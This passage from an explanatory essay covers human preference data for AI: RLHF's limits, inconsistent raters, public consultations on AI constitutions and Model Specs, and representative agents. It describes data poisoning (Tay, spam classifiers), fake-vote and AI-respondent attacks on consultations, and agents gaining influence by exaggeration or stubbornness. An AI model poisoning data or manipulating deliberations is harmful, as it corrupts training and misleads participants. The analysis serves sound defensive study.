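Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, however many people take part. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit by finding a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high.

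RLHF can do far worse when the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model is fitted to everyone's choices using one score per answer, and it is less accurate on pairs that people rarely compare. If the penalty effectively limits the trained model to two such answers, RLHF may favour the one that people like much less.

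These worst cases don't show how much satisfaction users of current chatbots are losing, but they suggest that collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily help. The result also applies to Chatbot Arena, which uses the same calculation, so its top model could be less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Both sets of theorems assume that people have definite preferences, which they either report or hide. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no definite preferences. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and may give a different answer a few months later.

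Two public sets of AI training data include cases in which one person rated very similar items on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the scores differed by that much in 36% of pairs.

Some of the PRISM pairs consisted of identical items. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical items differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to a preference made up on the spot. For example, a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Only one case seemed to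 reflect a real but unsettled opinion. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, and the researchers judged the cause of each one themselves.

Wording also had large effects on ratings. One PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The errors of PluriHarms raters did not look random, so they may not cancel out over many raters. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. For 18.6% of requests, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

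It is less clear that the new verdicts are better, because someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve the trained model. They also accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks the same answer 75% of the time still provides useful information.

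If some ratings come from raters who have no opinion, rewarding honesty won't fix those ratings. A rater with no opinion about a greeting, for example, has no true answer to report. The developer would have to ask a better question, or repeat some questions and give less weight to answers that keep changing.

### Do people really rate strategically?

The theorems prove that labellers can benefit from misreporting, but there is little direct evidence that they do it to influence a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other tasks.

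Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people play the ultimatum game, in which a partner proposes how to split $10 and neither player gets anything if the participant refuses. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would later face. This group refused offers of $3 or less more often than the others did. In a second experiment, people did the same even when only strangers would face the AI.

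*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found across five experiments that people playing a bargaining game rejected more unfair offers when told their choices would train an AI. The effect persisted when participants played again after being told that their choices would no longer be used for training. The stakes were tiny. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

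This may not be strategic reporting, although it looks like it. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Either way, a developer who treated their choices as ordinary behaviour would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

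In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues found clearer signs of strategic behaviour among 750 people using a music player. Participants who learned that the software mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who believed it mainly tracked listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations afterwards. In a survey, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like so that the software won't suggest too many similar ones.

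Those users get the whole benefit of a better playlist. A labeller whose ratings go into a large pool gains much less, and may care more about finishing quickly. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people checked AI-produced labels, found a weak tendency to report fewer errors in order to save work. Such underreporting also makes the data less accurate, even though the participants had no stake in what the AI would learn.

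People have corrupted training data on purpose in other settings. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, as Treiman and colleagues recount. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that attackers were also trying to corrupt the data used to train classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as spam and legitimate email. A spammer can do this by marking spam as legitimate.

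A spammer profits when a filter lets more spam through, and Tay's users seem to have acted for amusement or malice. Companies and political groups could have similar reasons to influence a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. They could probably do so more easily through thumbs-up buttons, which anyone with an account can click, than by getting hired as labellers. Outsiders can't check whether anyone has tried, because developers rarely publish these clicks.

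## Public consultations on how AI models should behave

Clicks and ratings change a chatbot one answer at a time, but they give people no direct say in its general rules. Developers write those rules in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. Each company has asked roughly a thousand people what the rules should be, then decided for itself what to do with the answers.

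### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

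Participants knew that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. They voted in Polis, the software used in Taiwan's Uber consultation. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced nonsense and repetition. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers cut the list to 275 statements, kept those with the highest consensus scores across Polis's opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

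The wording had to suit Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. A language model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. The developer then trains the chatbot on these choices, much as it would on human ratings.

At each stage, the organisers made choices that shaped the result:

| Stage | What the organisers chose | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
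| Recruitment | American adults with some knowledge of generative AI | Whose wishes counted as the public's |
| Opening statements | 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution | What participants took to be a suitable answer |
| Moderation | Removing duplicate, unclear, offensive and "irrelevant" statements, and rewriting others | Which statements people could vote on |
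| Scoring | Polis's consensus score, with two opinion groups | Statements that one group rejected had little chance |
| Cut-off | 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution | The pass mark, which came out at 0.723 |
| Merging | Combining similar statements | An idea gained no weight from being proposed often |
| Rewording | Instructions beginning "Choose the response that" | General hopes became a test for comparing two answers |
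| Training | Equal weight for all principles, and the same practice questions as for Anthropic's constitution | The model had to settle conflicts between principles |

Most of these choices are easy to defend, and the organisers published the anonymised votes so that others could test different choices. The moderators' judgement of which statements were relevant is now the hardest to defend. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent with access to email now can, and the public might disagree about whether it should.

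Participants agreed on most of the remaining statements. Huang and colleagues scored each statement's divisiveness as one minus the gap between the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed. The median score was 0.25, which a statement would get if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. The researchers suggest that public participation in AI development could "potentially transcend partisan divides". But people can approve of respect, honesty and clear answers without giving anything up. As the researchers acknowledge, the process did not ask what a chatbot should do when two principles conflict, which is where disagreement would be most likely.

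### How the trained model compared

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as scored from raters' choices | 6 (± 9) | 8 (± 9) |

The public's constitution made no clear difference to ability or helpfulness. The two models' harmlessness scores differed by 22 points, which is barely statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about which model scored higher, but, as in Chatbot Arena, users would hardly notice a gap of that size.

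The clearest difference was in social bias, measured with BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question can't be answered from the information given. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, which may explain part of the difference in bias.

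The public model scored two to three percentage points lower for every political group on a test of how closely a model's answers resemble Americans' political opinions. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A developer that judged public input by this test would have counted the result as a failure, even though participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer surveys the way they do.

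None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution, because the researchers had no method for doing so. They relied partly on examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

### What reached Claude

The public model was a research model. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from the project, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its products. This is a small result from more than a thousand proposals, although about half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution.

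In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of the character and values it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as its authors. Its acknowledgements include colleagues and external reviewers but no public consultation. Anthropic also drew on outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

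The public is involved mainly after publication. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that a published constitution lets people see what a company is trying to do, react to it and hold the company to account. They can also tell whether a behaviour they dislike is intended or a mistake. This is useful, but it gives the public less influence over the text than the 2023 participants had over theirs.

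### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. A third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons and rated criteria for a good answer.

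Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, as it did in later work, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

The 80% figure measures participants' agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI points out that this model had already learned from human preference data, so it may have shared participants' preferences for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

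OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, an AI model studied the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the changes that brought the AI rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as what participants would want when a user hints at suicide. But nobody asked participants whether they agreed with the proposed changes.

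### Which changes OpenAI accepted

OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals and adopted some. The main example in LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) is a clarification that models may write political content on any topic for "an unspecified or broad audience".

OpenAI did not adopt two changes that participants supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI thought could enable large-scale manipulation. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work.

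OpenAI's reason for the first refusal is sound. The survey showed people one answer at a time, so someone who liked a single tailored political message was not asked about ten million of them. But the same reasoning lets a company overrule the public whenever it can point to a risk that participants did not consider. Like vTaiwan, both companies' consultations are only at level 1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues.

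The public also has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes defaults, such as tone, which users can change, from hard rules, which they cannot. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that it would be less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in this hierarchy. Public input is therefore most likely to affect settings that users can already change themselves. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a revision, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

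OpenAI is not obliged to keep changes to the Model Spec that came from the public, and it revises the document often. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five core values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

### A second look at the same answers

In January 2026, OpenAI followed up on the survey with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 of the requests. Some criteria were written in advance and others by participants. *CoVal* tested them on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of pairs.

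The researchers also made a short version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some participants wanted the chatbot to object on moral grounds, while others wanted it to stay neutral and not scold. The short version includes neither criterion. Under it, the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the benefits of women in leadership and not encourage advertising for men only. As in Taiwan's Uber consultation, selecting for agreement left out a point on which people disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues kept the full version so that others could study such conflicts.

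The scoring rule for the full version would be risky if anything depended on the scores. People rated each criterion from −10 to 10, and a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of raters. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2, or 10. But when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it, so one person can give a demand the same weight by adding it and rating it 10. This matters little if the scores are used as a diagnostic tool, which is how Hitzig and colleagues offer them.

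### AI agents that speak for people

Few people have time for more than an occasional consultation. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that interviews a person and then argues for them with other people's agents.

The researchers first let the agents draft policies in ordinary language on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed at the earliest possible moment in 1,000 trials on how to govern swarms of AI agents. To find real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Broad principles seem to produce easy agreement among machines as well, which is another reason for caution about the consensus in Anthropic's consultation.

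In the main test, 746 Americans took part in three processes in random order. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, let an agent represent them in such a discussion, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction, out of 10, was 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for being represented by an agent, and 6.1 for the single AI.

The abstract reports that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure matches one of three satisfaction measures, while the others give about 58% for side-by-side ratings and 40% for ratings during the process. Agents recovered 82% of the gap in fairness, and people did not rate direct discussion as significantly fairer than using an agent. One participant said the agent had reflected their priorities accurately, while another felt theirs had been "steamrolled".

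These ratings are weak evidence of legitimacy because nobody controlled a real budget, the other side consisted of simulated people, and participants could not lose anything to a rival. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not experienced.

A separate experiment with 5,947 simulated deliberations tested what gave an agent (a simulated person) influence. The researchers compared the budget each agent wanted with the one the group adopted and scored their similarity out of 100. If an agent wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chooses four equal shares, a fifth of the money has moved, so the score is 80.

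Agents gained influence when told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. They also gained influence by speaking later and by stating their preferences in numbers. Agents told to exaggerate those numbers gained more influence than agents that gave none, but less than agents that gave honest ones. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. With so many deliberations, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

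If the outcome mattered, people would soon learn to ask for long-winded and stubborn agents, and those who could pay for a better model would have an advantage. Organisers can cap the length of messages and assign everyone the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent's turns, but have not tested this. Of the risks, manipulation worried participants most, and 80% were at least moderately worried about it.

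### What a binding vote would attract

So far, an attacker who corrupted one of these consultations would have gained only a chance to influence the developer's staff. If the results were binding, a few dozen votes could change the behaviour of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A political party might want a rule about election claims, and a supplement maker might want one about alternative medicine.

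In Anthropic's consultation, an attacker might have needed only a few votes to exclude a statement that was close to the pass mark. The 275 statements received an average of about 140 votes each, or 70 from each opinion group if the groups were the same size. Suppose 61 of the 70 people in each group agreed with a statement. Polis's usual formula would give it a score of 0.74, just above the pass mark of 0.723. If two false participants were counted in one of the groups and voted "disagree", the score would fall to 0.72 and the statement would be excluded.

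Adding a principle takes more effort. A statement with 56 of 70 votes in each group scores 0.63, and it would take about 57 false participants, split between the groups, to raise it above the threshold. Real votes would be less evenly spread, and false votes might change how participants are grouped. But even a careful survey of a thousand people leaves little margin against false participants trying to keep a rule out of a constitution.

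### Eighteen million false comments

An American consultation in 2017 shows how large an attack can be even when the result is not binding. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

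More than 8.5 million comments came from a $4.2 million campaign funded by the broadband industry, or about 50 cents each. Contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters of repeal, but mostly submitted comments in the names of people who had never agreed to them. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. In 2021 three of the contractors agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million comments under invented names.

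The FCC repealed the rule in December 2017 by three votes to two. It argued that the false comments had not affected its decision, because an agency weighs arguments and does not count comments. That may be right, but it does not explain why the industry paid for them. Apparent public support helps officials defend a decision politically, so it has value even if the consultation is not binding.

Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, could still find out what real commenters thought by setting aside form letters and duplicates. Of the roughly 800,000 unique comments that remained, 99.7% opposed repeal. His method worked because most of the false comments came from templates. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a health programme in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments on the programme before he told the government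 and withdrew them. In a test, people could not tell them from comments written by humans.

### Survey respondents that aren't people

OpenAI and Anthropic recruited limited samples instead of using open comment forms, which would stop an attack like the student's. But AI programs can pose as people in online survey samples. In a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described a program that completes surveys as an invented person, with a consistent age, education and memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and bots.

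Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the apparent leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Most surveys would need more because that race was very close, but the statements near the pass mark in Anthropic's consultation were just as close.

The experiment showed what a program can do, but it didn't measure how many survey respondents are programs today. Companies that run survey panels reply that they do more than ask trick questions. Some check identity documents and look for signs of automation, such as unnatural typing or mouse movements. These checks raise the cost well above five cents, but someone who passes the identity check can still let an AI answer. Westwood recommends relying less on online panels that almost anyone can join. Researchers can instead draw addresses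 at random and invite people by post, which is slower and much more expensive.

### Who should decide

One position is that the developer should make the decision and use public input as evidence, because the developer has to make the rules work together, knows about risks that a survey cannot show, and takes the blame if something goes wrong. Both companies have treated public input this way so far. This approach requires an honest sample but not a binding vote. Its weakness is that the company also profits from the model. On the blog Open Thinkering, Belshaw quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's judgement that Claude's constitution "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy".

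Governments could in principle supply that legitimacy by writing the rules themselves. In the United States, however, regulating the contents of AI constitutions raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, according to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026). A company could still commit in advance to adopt whatever a public process decides, within stated limits.

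The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a global assembly of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, to decide how AI models should behave. AI affects people everywhere, and no parliament represents them all. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, and assembly members, unlike participants in a 20-minute survey, have time to question experts and change their minds. Landemore has long argued that a diverse group can reach better decisions than a small group of experts. But Anthis and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Benson suggesting that the benefit of diversity shrinks as problems become larger and more complex, and deciding how AI models should behave is a large and complex problem.

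Audrey Tang also favours citizens' assemblies, and Taiwan held one on a related problem in 2024. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to recruit people to discuss online scams, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. About 450 people took part by video in small groups. They wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses, and parliament passed a law along those lines within months. The result cost powerful companies money, so this was a higher-stakes test than either developer's survey. But the assembly was only advisory, and there was little public disagreement about whether scams should be stopped.

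Others doubt that any majority should set a model's values. A majority may want a chatbot to treat a minority's religion or way of life with contempt, and counting the votes correctly does not make that right. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, has also pointed out that before anyone can add up society's views, someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A vote cannot settle these questions because any vote already assumes answers to them. The table of choices in Anthropic's consultation gives examples.

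Huang and colleagues offer a partial reply, drawn from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that people who disagree about values may still accept a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. Another reply is to reduce the number of collective decisions by letting users choose their own settings or by offering several sets of defaults, which OpenAI mentions as future work. That works for tone and political emphasis, but not for rules that protect third parties, such as a refusal to help build weapons, because one user's choice would affect everyone else.

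### What a lottery protects

Random selection makes Sybil attacks much harder, because organisers choose the participants and an attacker cannot join just by creating accounts. If organisers draw a 150-member assembly from a register of 10 million people, and an attacker has added 1,000 false names, those names will fill an average of 0.015 seats. Most real people decline such invitations, which helps the attacker. If only one in 20 real people accepts but every false identity does, the average rises to about 0.3 seats. In an open Polis vote, all 1,000 false identities could take part, as many as the entire sample in Anthropic's consultation.

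This protection depends on a reliable register, and no register covers the whole world. For the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 points on a map. Local organisations near each point then recruited candidates, and a second lottery picked the 100 members. This was sensible, but it relied on the honesty of many local recruiters. Recruitment can go wrong even for a national assembly. In 2018, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly dropped seven replacement members after it emerged that a recruiter for the polling company had found them through personal contacts.

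An attacker who knows the members' names can try to influence them directly instead of creating false identities. In an assembly of 150, a majority is 76 people, and a company with billions at stake could try to bribe, lobby or frighten them. Organisers can keep names private until the end, but then outsiders find it harder to check who the members are. Members who meet online may also let an AI speak for them, which is harder to do in person.

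A lottery also doesn't control who writes the question, picks the experts or summarises the discussion. An AI company that paid for an assembly on its own model would have to give those jobs to someone else, or critics could reasonably say that it had used the briefing to determine the answer.

Consulting the public also does not make an authority keep its word. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to put forward "without filter" the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members were chosen at random. He later rejected some of the proposals, and his government weakened others. At their last meeting, in 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.
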